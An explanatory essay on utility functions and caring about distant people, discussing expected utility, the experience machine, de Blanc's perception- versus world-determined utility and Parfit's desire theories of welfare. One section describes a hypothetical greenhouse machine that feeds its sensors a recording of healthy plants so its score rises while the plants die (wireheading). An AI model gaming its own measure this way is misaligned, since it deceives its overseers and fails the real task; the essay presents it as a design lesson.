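# Caring about distant people: felt well-being, impartial concern and the utility function

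## Two meanings of utility, and the question about distant people

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists use these functions to describe and predict choices, and philosophers use them to work out how a person should choose when she can't be sure what will happen. Before the word "utility" was used this way, it meant pleasure and the absence of pain for a long time. People still confuse the two meanings, especially when somebody cares about people whose lives never affect hers.

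Suppose Nora sends $100 each spring to a charity that repairs village wells in a country she has never visited. The charity sends no letters or photographs. She won't learn which village got the money or whether its pump still works in ten years, and the villagers won't learn about her. Are those villagers in her utility function?

Some will say that of course they are, since she pays for them. Others will say that they can't be, since nothing that happens at the well ever reaches her, and that she must be buying a good feeling about herself. The two camps may disagree less than they think, because they may mean different things by "utility".

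### Three outcomes and their numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She can end up dry with nothing to carry (utility 10), dry but carrying the umbrella (5), or wet (0). The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

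The order of the numbers is not enough to settle this. If we replace 10, 5 and 0 with 8, 4 and 2, the walker still ranks the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 4.4 and taking it to 4. The gaps between the numbers must therefore mean something too, and we usually define them by asking about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and we adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 3/4 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, and both sets of numbers represent her preferences equally well.

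Nora's problem can have exactly the same shape as the walker's. Say that another donor may or may not pay for the repair.

| Utility | The walker | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dry, nothing to carry | The other donor pays, the well works, Nora keeps her $100 |
| 5 | Dry, carrying an umbrella | Nora pays and the well works |
| 0 | Wet | Nora keeps her $100 and the well stays broken |

If the chance that no other donor turns up is 0.6, the expected utility is 5 for giving and 4 for keeping the money. The calculation works the same way as the walker's. None of Nora's outcomes includes anything she will see, hear or feel.

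### What the axioms leave open

Is that allowed? The standard foundation for expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns a person's preferences over lotteries, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
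- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good, to her, as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, that order survives when the same chance of some third thing C replaces part of each.

She can be represented as maximising the expected value of a utility function if and only if her preferences meet all four. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

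Some people reject continuity because they think no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10, although most of them would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. That dispute is about the pattern of a person's preferences, but the axioms put no limit on what the preferences are about. The book chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with a man, Peter, who would rather have a side serving of mouse droppings than one of carrots. Ordinary utility theory gives no ground for calling that preference irrational by itself. It becomes a problem only if Peter also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. Likewise, if Nora would rather repair the well than buy a coat, and would rather buy a coat than a good dinner, the axioms require her to prefer the well to the dinner. They don't require her to rank the coat above the well.

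The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states, "Expected utility theory does not require that preferences be selfish or self-interested." A person can prefer giving to charity over lavish dinners, or prefer dying to letting their child die, and still have a valid utility function. People can also have preferences about things they cannot affect, such as preferring that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico.

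If the description of an outcome may include anything that matters to the agent, a modeller can make almost any behaviour count as consistent by redescribing the outcomes. Suppose Nora's choices between the well and the coat go round in circles, depending on what else is on offer. The modeller can treat "the well, when the alternative was a coat" and "the well, when the alternative was a dinner" as different outcomes, and the inconsistency disappears. Some philosophers respond by limiting which differences between outcomes may count. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, accept the result and treat the theory as a way of organising a person's desires and beliefs, not as a test she could fail. Either way, we learn rather little from the fact that the villagers can go into Nora's utility function, and it's much harder to say whether they belong there.

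### The toaster that gives shocks

The older meaning of "utility" supports the view that Nora must be buying a feeling. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) gave the two meanings separate names. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which the umbrella numbers measure. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is while it lasts, which is close to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789.

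Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one shocks him when he removes the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, so the shock plainly hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten it, and he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The two toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

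Economists had two standard reasons for dropping experienced utility. They held that nobody can measure it, and that nobody needs to, because a rational person who wants pleasant experiences will choose them anyway. The toaster is an exotic counterexample to the second reason, but Kahneman and colleagues also described an experiment on people with ordinary memories. Each of 32 participants held a hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more, yet 69 percent chose it when asked which trial to repeat. They seem to have relied on a memory that averaged the worst moment and the last one, in which duration hardly counted.

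Nora's case looks like the reverse of the toaster case. The patient has an experience that doesn't affect his choice, while Nora's choice is affected by an outcome that apparently gives her no experience. The comparison is limited, because the patient is making a mistake he would correct if he could remember, and it isn't clear that Nora is making one.

The three authors say early on that they don't endorse Bentham's picture of pleasure and pain as the "sovereign masters" of human action. The paper's title makes it easy to misread as support for the view that people, Nora included, are always after good feelings. The analysis applies only where a "separate value judgment" has already picked out experienced utility as a relevant standard, and the authors add that this isn't so for all human outcomes. It probably is for a painful medical procedure, but they don't say whether it is for a gift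 to strangers.

### Welfare, and a way of writing concern down

A third meaning of "utility" is welfare, or how well a person's life goes for that person, and it causes at least as much confusion. A man whose business partner is secretly robbing him may feel fine all year, but many people would still say that his life is going worse than he thinks. Some theories hold that welfare consists entirely of feelings, so the man is fine until he finds out. Others hold that it consists in getting what one wants, which has strange results when one of the things a person wants is for a sick stranger on a train to recover.

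The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists use "utility" both for a person's good and for the function that represents her preferences, and then switch between the two meanings. They tend to assume that a thing is better for a person exactly when she prefers it. On that assumption, Nora is better off when a village she couldn't find on a map has a working well, because she prefers that it have one. Maybe she is, but showing this requires an argument about welfare, and there isn't one in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

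With welfare separated from preference, there is a simple way to write down what Nora's concern might look like:

U = w₀ + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

U is her utility in the choosing sense, the number that ranks outcomes for her. Her own welfare is w₀, and w₁ to wₙ are the welfare of each other person. The a in front of each of these other terms is her concern weight for that person, which is how much a unit of that person's welfare counts to her when a unit of her own counts as 1. A weight of 0 means that the person's welfare makes no difference to her in itself, and a negative weight means spite. If every weight is 1, she counts everyone's welfare as much as her own, as she might if she ranked outcomes while setting aside who she is.

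Suppose giving away $100 lowers Nora's welfare by 2 units, and she gives her brother's welfare a weight of 0.5 and each villager's a weight of 0.01. The money would raise her brother's welfare by 5 units, which add 2.5 to her utility, so giving it to him would leave her utility 0.5 higher. The well would raise the welfare of 400 villagers by one unit each, which adds 400 × 0.01 = 4, for a net gain of 2. She therefore sends the money abroad. If each villager's weight were 0.004, the well would add only 1.6, less than the 2 units she loses, so she would give the money to her brother.

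The formula is handy, but it assumes several things that the axioms don't provide, including a common unit for different people's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two travellers who have identical utility functions over Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, even though the destinations range from "living hell" to "a dream come true" for one and only from bad to quite bad for the other. Their choices between lotteries don't reveal this difference.

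Risk is another difficulty. Anyone who takes the expected value of this sum treats one unit of welfare for certain as just as good as an even chance of two units or none. Broome finds that assumption implausible on its face, though he mentions that it has a theoretical defence. A modeller who shares his doubt can use a curved function of welfare instead of the plain sum.

We also need to be careful about what we count in w₀ and what we count in the terms after it. If Nora feels a little happier on the day she gives, that happiness is part of her own welfare and belongs in w₀. The weights should reflect only the concern that remains after her own gains are counted. If her welfare is simply the satisfaction of all her preferences, then w₀ already includes the working well, and the villagers' terms count it a second time.

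### Ends and means

A landlord may want his tenants to keep their jobs, and he might even pay for a training course to help them do so. But if all he wants is the rent, their welfare has a weight of 0 in his utility function, and their jobs matter to him only as a means of getting paid. If the rent were guaranteed, he would no longer care whether they kept their jobs.

Decision theorists build this distinction into their basic terms. Outcomes are what a person prefers for their own sake, and acts are what she prefers for the sake of the outcomes they may bring. Nora wants to make a bank transfer because it pays for a pump, and she wants the pump because it gives people clean water. The transfer looks the same whether she wants the villagers to be healthy for its own sake or for the sake of some state of her own, such as relief from guilt. In the second case, her utility function could be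 perception-determined, meaning that it depends only on what she herself will perceive or feel.

So "are they in her utility function?" is really several questions, and a person can say yes to one and no to another.

What happens to the villagers may not affect how she feels. The pump can break down in August without changing her experience. Thinking of them may please her in spring, but she would have the same thought whether or not the pump worked.

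Her welfare may not depend at all on what happens to distant people. Someone who thinks welfare consists only of feelings will probably agree, but someone who thinks it consists in getting what one wants may not.

Distant people may play no part in her choices. She could sincerely hope they do well but never face a decision that affects them, as with the hurricane, or she could give that hope so little weight that it never changes a decision.

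The villagers may instead be absent from the function that best describes Nora's choices, even though those choices help them. Perhaps Nora promised her mother that she would give every spring, and would send the same $100 if the well served four people instead of 400. A function with a term for each villager's welfare would then predict her choices badly. One with a term for keeping the promise would do better, but perhaps no function of outcomes would fit her choices at all.

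## A sick friend and two pills: can utility depend on more than experience?

Nora's villagers are so far away that it is hard to tell whether she wants them to have water or only likes to think of herself as someone who helps. It is easier to tell with a close friend, and a reader of Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, made up a case that separates the two motives.

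Your best friend is dying, and you have two pills but can use only one. If he takes the first, he will be cured, but his body will give off a pheromone that leaves you convinced for the rest of your life that he died, and you will never meet again. If you take the second, he will die, but you will always be sure that he recovered and moved to another planet, and you will occasionally hallucinate a pleasant conversation with him.

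The reader presumed that you would choose the cure. That choice makes your own experience much worse, because you will grieve for years over a man who is alive and well, and you'll never notice anything good that came of it. The comforting pill would have spared you that grief. So if you choose the cure, you seem to want your friend to live, not just to believe that he does.

Another reader objected that a hallucination good enough to pass for your friend might have a mind of its own, in which case the comforting pill would replace one person with another. We can avoid this by having the pill cause only the false belief that he is alive somewhere, without any imagined conversations.

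In de Blanc's terms, pleasure minus pain is a perception-determined utility function. A world-determined function may depend on any fact, such as the number of living humans. You should take the comforting pill if your utility is pleasure minus pain, but give your friend the cure if your utility gives enough weight to his survival.

### A calculation inside your mind

De Blanc was attacking an argument that nobody could have anything but a perception-determined function. It goes like this:

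1. Your decisions depend on the state of your mind. Once we fix that state, the outside world makes no further difference to what you decide. If your friend recovered overnight and you haven't heard, you'll still reach for the pills.
2. So the input to your utility function must be a state of your mind, not a state of the world.
3. So when you choose between outcomes, all you can compare is the experiences you expect to have.

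People who accept this would say that a woman willing to die to save others must expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life. De Blanc doubts that a brain can produce that much satisfaction, but admits to having no good reference for this. Forty years contain about 1.26 billion seconds. If she would have spent them mildly content, ten seconds of satisfaction would have to be more than 120 million times as intense to make up for them.

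The argument could still be sound even if that story about heroes is silly. De Blanc thinks it goes wrong after the first step, and uses two diagrams to show where. Both have a large box for your mind, in which you work out the possible futures a plan might lead to. Each imagined future contains, among other things, a small box for the mind you would have in that future. In one diagram, the utilities come only from the small boxes, so only the pleasure and pain you would feel count. In the other, they can come from anything in the imagined futures, including how many people there are and how many of them have ice cream cones.

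Both calculations take place entirely within the large box, which is all the first step requires. The second step follows only if we confuse the large box with the small ones. A forecaster working in an office can calculate tomorrow's weather outside it.

Preferences about one's own experience and preferences about the world beyond it can both satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. As one reader pointed out, an agent could care only about the number of paperclips in its field of vision, and nothing for the rest of the universe, and still be perfectly coherent. De Blanc has shown that a person is free to care about more than her own future perceptions. Whether people do is a factual question that a diagram can't settle.

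### A false belief that scores 10

The distinction matters a great deal to anyone who has to build an agent. JGWeissman (2010), in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, compares two ways of programming one. Say that a programmer wants a machine to keep the plants in a greenhouse alive. She writes a function that scores the state of the greenhouse, using whatever the machine knows at the time. The machine can repair the watering system, or it can feed its own sensors a recording of healthy plants. JGWeissman uses letters instead of numbers, but these numbers have the right order:

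| Action | Utility of what really happens | Utility the machine will later calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Play the recording | 1 | 10 |
| Repair the watering system | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the programmer tells the machine to pick the action after which its scoring function will return the highest number. The machine compares 10 with 6, plays the recording, and lets the plants die. This kind of failure is called wireheading. She might have expected the design to work, since the machine's beliefs usually match the world, but it fails once some action can make those beliefs false.

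Now suppose she keeps the same scoring function but tells it to apply the function today, to the results it currently predicts. It predicts that the recording will leave the plants dead, so it compares a score of 1 with a score of 6 and repairs the watering system.

The same table describes the pills, with the comforting pill in place of the recording. You know now that if you take it, your friend will die and you will later think he's fine.

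One reader of JGWeissman's post argued that a rational agent couldn't even see the recording as an option, because the agent would have to conclude that the same result is worth both 1 and 10. The reply was that the agent only has to conclude that the result is worth 1 and that its future self will think it is worth 10. People often do this, for example when they set a clock ten minutes fast, knowing it's wrong but hoping to believe it in the morning.

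Another reader raised a problem that is harder to resolve. Happiness might be what we want, or it might be a sometimes faulty gauge of whether we are getting the other things we want. A drug that produces happiness directly is ideal if happiness is what we want, but if it is only a gauge, most entertainment seems fraudulent, since a film can make us glad about a rescue that never happened. Most people probably want both happiness and the other things, and a utility function can have terms for both, so a person can enjoy the film and still give their friend the cure.

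### Nothing to go on but sense data

Another reply to de Blanc grants that the two kinds of function look different but holds that they are the same in practice. An agent has only its sense data and internal state to work with, so it must reconstruct the world from what it has perceived before it can apply a function about the world. On this view, any world-determined function that an agent can calculate is perception-determined.

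This is partly right, because concern for a friend can be expressed as a function of your perceptions. We can score each possible complete record of everything you will ever perceive by how likely it is, given that record, that your friend lived. The average of these scores, weighted by the probability of each record, is the chance that he lives. An agent that maximises the expected score will therefore make the same choices as one that maximises his chance of survival.

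But that function still picks the cure. If you swallow the comforting pill, the record includes the moment you learned what the pill does, even though you later forget that moment. Given that record, he very likely died. The function uses your perceptions only as evidence about him, regardless of how they feel.

Anyone who thinks we can only want experiences needs a utility function in which experiences count for their own sake. We learn about everything through our senses, but that doesn't give us such a function. It seems best to reserve the name "perception-determined" for functions in which perceptions count because of how things will seem or feel to the agent, since those are the functions that favour the comforting pill.

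### The satisfaction of choosing the cure

A defender of experience can also appeal to present feelings instead of future ones, as one of de Blanc's readers did in a mild defence. You say that you would die for others because it pleases you now to think of yourself as that sort of person. If the day came, you would do it because, in that moment, destroying your picture of yourself would feel worse than dying. By the same reasoning, you choose the cure because handing it over feels noble and swallowing the other pill would feel vile. Economists call a similar feeling the warm glow of giving.

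This explanation fits the choice, but we would have to explain every other choice the same way, so no choice could count as evidence against it. If only present feelings count, people save for retirement because saving feels good today or because not saving feels bad, and never in order to be comfortable at 80.

Another reader suggested a nastier test. Would you kill someone for $100 if you would forget it and never find out? An agent that cares only about its future experiences would probably say yes. Others replied that hardly anyone would admit to being willing, so the reader asked instead what you would actually do, and allowed a higher price. The defender of present feelings can still say that agreeing would horrify you, and that avoiding the horror is worth more than the money. Suppose, then, that you could first take a drug that made agreeing feel pleasant. Most people would presumably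 refuse that offer too, and their wish to avoid horror would be a strange explanation, since the drug would have removed it.

A sermon published in 1726 by Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, helps explain why choosing the cure would feel good. Butler was arguing against what philosophers now call psychological hedonism, the view that every desire is ultimately a desire for one's own pleasure. He observed that we enjoy eating food but not swallowing stones because we have an appetite only for food. The appetite is for the food itself, and the pleasure comes from getting it. In the same way, saving your friend pleases you because you want him to live. If you didn't care about him, handing him the pill would bring you little, if any, pleasure.

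Butler granted that the desire and the pleasure are both yours. But if that were enough to make an action self-interested, every action would be self-interested, and we would need another word to distinguish a man who helps his friend because he likes him from one who does it for the inheritance.

This answer has limits. Some pleasures don't depend on an earlier desire. The smell of bread from a bakery can please someone who wasn't thinking about food. A hedonist can also agree that you now want food but say you came to want it because eating was pleasant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Silverstein made a similar claim in 2000, that pleasure determines how all our desires form.

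You can want your friend to live even if you grew fond of him because he made you laugh. If all you wanted now were to laugh, the comforting pill would be enough. A utility function represents only what you desire, not how you came to desire it. If you'd choose the cure, the function that describes your choice needs a term for your friend's life.

### The experience machine

The reader who invented the pills relied on other readers to agree about what they would do, but researchers have surveyed people about a related and much more famous case. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You wouldn't know that you were in the tank. In the original version you sign up for two years at a time, and in a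 1989 version you plug in for life. Other people can plug in too, so you needn't stay outside to look after them.

Nozick expected most people to refuse. Philosophers have mainly used that refusal against the theory that a person's welfare consists only of how her life feels from the inside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it also bears on psychological hedonism, because people who refuse are choosing the less pleasant option.

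Most people do refuse the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed first-year students in two marketing classes and two philosophy classes. Of the 79 who responded to Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (about 84 percent) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version and found that 71 percent preferred reality.

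Why they refuse is less clear. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a study that reversed the case. A man comes to your door and tells you that, because of a mistake, your brain has been in an experience machine all along. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) quotes the whole story, in which the man says you can stay and have your memory of the conversation removed, or go back to your real life. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the participants were undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. When De Brigard told them nothing about their real lives, 54 percent chose to go back. The figure was 13 percent when they learned that they were really in a maximum security prison, and only 50 percent when they learned that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

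In a second study, De Brigard told participants in the neutral version that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and 59 percent chose to stay in the machine. De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are because the drawbacks of leaving them seem larger than the advantages. On this view, most of us refuse Nozick's machine because we start outside it.

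The groups were tiny, and the 13 percent who chose prison were three people out of 24. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents that figure as the share who chose reality once they imagined starting in the machine, but a prison cell is a very unattractive sample of reality. The neutral versions, in which roughly half chose reality, make a better comparison. The general pattern does seem to hold up. Weijers reports that another philosopher, Basil Smith, used a similar story with a more varied group from two countries and found that 71 percent would stay.

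Smith didn't think this was a bias, however. If you leave the machine, you lose everyone you have known and every place you are used to, and it may be rational to want to keep them. The Monaco result fits this explanation as well as it fits De Brigard's.

#### How much is status quo bias?

Weijers tried to reduce the bias with a story about a stranger named Boris, who has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. He had nearly all of his best experiences in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life. Since he is equally used to both, neither is his status quo. About 55 percent of participants said the machine would be best for him.

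That is around 40 percentage points more than chose the machine in Nozick's version. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, breaks the difference into three steps. Removing distracting details from the story accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and giving the stranger a half-and-half past for another 12. The half-and-half past also made a 12-point difference in an earlier run of the experiment, where 60 percent chose the machine for the stranger with such a past and 48 percent for the stranger without one. So neutralising the status quo by itself accounts for a fairly modest part of the shift. Its effect could be larger when people choose for themselves, because they have more to lose than Boris's advisers do.

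The Boris survey leaves another explanation open, because the machine gives Boris a far more enjoyable life. Someone might think contact with reality is good for him but so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested this by making Boris equally happy either way. Of 81 participants recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life.

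Participants could not answer that both lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards as a serious flaw. But Rowland also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, which is a decent reply to the objection. A harder problem to answer is that even someone who is 99 percent sure that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose reality, because Boris loses no pleasure by it. The survey shows which life people prefer when pleasure is equal, but not how much pleasure they would give up for reality.

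Hindriks and Douven instead replaced the machine with an experience pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29 percent to 53 percent. But the pill changes only how good you feel, not your perception of the world. Taking it would be like giving the sick friend the cure and then taking something for your grief, which is compatible with wanting him to live.

#### The people outside the machine

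If De Brigard is right that people refuse Nozick's machine largely because they are used to their lives, that would weaken the case that they value reality as such. But it wouldn't show that they are seeking pleasant experiences. A woman who refuses purely out of attachment to her present life is turning down years of greater pleasure, even though she would never miss that life once she was inside. Her choice doesn't fit a utility function of pleasure minus pain any better than a refusal based on a principled love of reality would.

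A hedonist can say that someone who refuses to plug in to the experience machine is avoiding the distress she feels now at the thought of it, as people avoid the dentist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this plausibly explains some refusals, but there is no evidence that it explains most of them.

Some of the most interesting reasons people give for not plugging into Nozick's experience machine concern other people. One of Weijers's participants wrote, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others." In Löhr's 2018 study of philosophers, one participant couldn't ignore a husband and son, and another said that a girlfriend would be sad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these answers, along with worries that the machine might break down, as possible failures to follow the instructions. Nozick had said that there was no need to stay out for other people's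 sake, and the question was meant to be about what is good for the person who plugs in.

Such answers are noise in a study of welfare, but they are very good evidence about whether other people appear in a person's utility function. These participants read that they could have any experience they wanted, including that of a happy family, and some of them still thought about what would happen to their actual families.

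Weijers returned to the subject of relationships in 2019, asking 140 Americans in an online survey whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them better experiences, including time with improved versions of their favourite people. They would meet no real people there. Of this group, 42 percent said they should accept. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever the participant did. In this group, 68 percent said they should accept.

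The machine offers the same experiences in both stories, and they are better than the ones outside. Somebody who cared only about how her life would feel should accept both times. The 26-point rise suggests that many people who stay out do so for the sake of the real people they would leave behind. But the family's departure also disrupts the status quo, so De Brigard's explanation predicts a rise too. The instructions also told participants to consider only what was best for themselves and ignore the effects on others. People may have declined because they wanted real company, which is different from wanting their relatives to do well.

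De Brigard (2025) still holds the same position in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. The paper adds risk aversion to the reasons people might reject the machine, and points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences. But those users can log out, and many of the people they meet there are real.

The two pills avoid much of this difficulty. Neither keeps things as they are, and you lose your friend's company whichever you choose, so you have no relationship left to protect. Your only reason to choose the cure is that he lives. None of these surveys included the pills, though the answers would be easier to interpret.

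### Which of these people is me?

Wei Dai (2011) argues in *Where do selfish values come from?* that selfishness is not as simple as it has looked so far, when only concern for others seemed to need defending. People apparently care more about themselves than about others, and Dai lists three ways to write that into an agent.

You could give the agent a utility function that depends only on its perceptions. The agent feels only its own pleasures and pains, so if those are all that count, it will look after itself. One reader found this unsurprising and was more puzzled that anyone cares about pains she can't feel.

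You could give an agent a fixed world-determined utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent and assigns higher utility when whoever fits that description does well. Humans can't work this way, since we aren't born with detailed descriptions of ourselves in our brains.

You could also give the agent a world-determined utility function that changes as it learns. The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation, so after enough observations it cares only about itself.

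In a comment, Dai illustrates a problem with the perception-determined design. Suppose you are about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between taking 1 unit of pleasure for itself and giving 2 units to the other copy. Before the copying, both copies are your future selves, so you want the one with the choice to give the 2 units away. But that copy will be selfish in the same way you are, and it won't feel the other copy's pleasure, so it will take the 1 unit. Since you can foresee this, even by your own selfish standard you have a reason to turn yourself into a different kind of agent before you are copied, if you can.

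A fixed description may remove the problem. If the description fits both copies equally well, the copy with the choice will count the other's pleasure as much as its own and give the other the 2 units. But then it is no longer selfish in the ordinary sense, because it gives up its own pleasure for someone else's.

One reader suggested that an agent can point to itself without needing a description of itself. A computer can store the position of a piece of data on its own disk, and the same position on another computer will pick out something else. "Me" could work similarly. That would explain how a newborn can be selfish without knowing anything about itself, but it doesn't solve the copying problem. Each copy's "me" would point to a different person, and the copy with the choice would again take the 1 unit.

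Under the design that learns to be selfish, a person might think that the narrowing of her values had been a mistake and try to restore her earlier ones. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would care about everyone again. Dai doesn't say whether she should, and concludes only that "selfishness may offer just as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism."

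In the formula for Nora's concern, w₀ stood for her own welfare and every other person had a weight. That works because there is only one Nora. If someone copied her, we would have to decide whether to include the second Nora's welfare in w₀ or give her a separate weight, as we do for other people. Either choice is consistent with the axioms of expected utility.

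## Parfit's stranger on the train: does getting what you want for others make you better off?

If you give your dying friend the cure, he lives and you grieve for him for the rest of your life. A utility function that describes your choice needs a term for his survival. It is less obvious that his survival did you any good, because your own years were no better even though you got what you badly wanted.

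A close friend is part of your life in so many ways that the case is hard to judge. The British philosopher Derek Parfit used a stranger instead. On a train, you talk to a man who has what everyone believes is a fatal disease. You feel for him and strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and within a month or two you may have forgotten him. He later recovers, but you never hear about it. Has his recovery made your life go any better?

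Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the book *Reasons and Persons*, answers that it hasn't. (The train comes from an earlier chapter, as Heathwood points out in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*. In the appendix the two simply meet.)

Parfit's target is one form of the desire theory of welfare, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. She gets what she wants if it comes about, whether or not she feels satisfied. This gives the theory an advantage over hedonism in the case of a man whose business partner is secretly robbing him. He wants an honest partner and doesn't have one, so on this theory he is worse off, however cheerful he feels.

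In its unrestricted form, the theory counts every desire a person has. Your wish for the stranger came true, so the theory implies that your life improved on the day he recovered, without your knowing. It also implies that the more you wanted him to recover, the more you gained. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, discusses the stranger together with an odder example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which you want the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. Forrester agrees with Kagan that you are no better off if it is.

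The doubt is only about whether the stranger's recovery benefits you, not about whether you wanted it. If the conductor had collected money for his treatment, you might have given $50, and anyone trying to predict that would need to know that you cared about him.

### Ruth gives away her savings

You gave up nothing for the stranger's recovery, but a related problem arises when helping somebody is expensive. Suppose Ruth, who is 61, has saved $60,000 for her retirement and sends all of it to a hospital abroad that performs cataract operations. She has read the hospital's accounts, and nobody has pressured her. She knows she will now have to work until she is 70, with a bad back. Most people would say she has made a sacrifice.

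Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that a popular kind of desire theory can't allow this. On that theory, what is best for a person is whatever she would most want, all things considered, if she had full information. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, knows what it will cost her, and could have done something else that would have been better for her.
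2. When a person acts voluntarily, she does what she most wants to do.
3. If welfare consists in the satisfaction of all one's desires, then whatever a fully informed person most wants to do is best for her.
4. So, on that theory, a fully informed person who acts voluntarily never had a better option for herself.
5. So no fully informed, voluntary act is a self-sacrifice.
6. But some such acts are self-sacrifices, and Ruth's looks like one.
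7. So welfare does not consist in the satisfaction of all one's desires.

We can apply the formula we used for Nora. Suppose that losing the money lowers Ruth's own welfare by 30 units, and that the operations raise the patients' welfare by 5,000 units in total. If she gives each patient a concern weight of 0.01, the operations add 50 to her utility, so giving raises it by 20 overall, which explains why she gives. But someone who accepts the third step must treat the 20 as a gain in Ruth's welfare. On this view, if her nephew later offered to make up some of her loss, he would be mistaken, because she hadn't lost anything.

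Thomas Schwartz independently made much the same objection in an essay for Miller and Williams's collection *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (1982). A father and his daughter both badly need medical treatment, and he can afford it for only one of them. He chooses her. If whatever he prefers is good for him, then her treatment does him more good than his own would have done. By the same reasoning, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the others does himself some good. Schwartz concluded that the theory amounts to psychological egoism, the doctrine that everyone ultimately seeks only their own good. The theory makes this doctrine true by definition, without any evidence about what people seek.

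The second step is questionable, since Ruth might give because she thinks she ought to, while wanting very much to keep the money. Overvold replied that "want" here covers anything that moves a person to act, including a sense of duty. This defends the second step but makes the third harder to believe. If "what she most wants" means only "what she ends up doing, for whatever reason", it is unclear why getting it should make her life go well.

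Overvold also thought it would be a mistake to repair the theory by declaring that only selfish acts promote welfare, because an unselfish act can benefit the person who does it. If Ruth makes friends through the hospital and hardly misses the money, giving may turn out to be the best thing she ever did for herself.

### Desires about one's own life

Overvold's repair was to count only desires for things that couldn't happen at a given time unless the person existed at that time. Ruth can't have a painless back at 65 unless she exists at 65, so that desire counts. A weaver abroad could recover his sight whether or not Ruth existed, so her desire for him to recover it doesn't count. If she had considered only the desires that count, she would have kept her savings. The gift is therefore a sacrifice, and the stranger's recovery no longer benefits you.

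A desire for someone else's good can easily pass this test if it is worded to include the person who has it. In an essay in Miller and Williams's collection, Overvold considers a man who wants his present wife to be happy. She can't be his present wife unless he is alive, so his desire passes, although it is a desire for her happiness. Ruth's desire would pass too if she wanted to live in a world in which the weaver can see. Overvold's answer was to imagine the person without the desires that don't involve her, and to ask what she would choose then. If Ruth wanted to live in such a world only because she wanted the weaver to see, she would no longer want to live in it. But if she cared little about the weaver and longed to be the person who restored somebody's sight, her desire would remain, and the gift may be good for her after all.

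The philosopher David Velleman raises an objection that is harder to answer, which Barrett (2025) cites in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*. A person must exist to do her duty, so if Ruth most wants to do her duty, that desire passes the test, and her gift is once again the best thing for her. It would be odd if people who give from duty, of all people, could never make a sacrifice.

Parfit's own repair, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life, and it deals with the trick differently. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where this later happened, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Likewise, nothing happens in Ruth's life when the weaver sees again, however Ruth words her wish.

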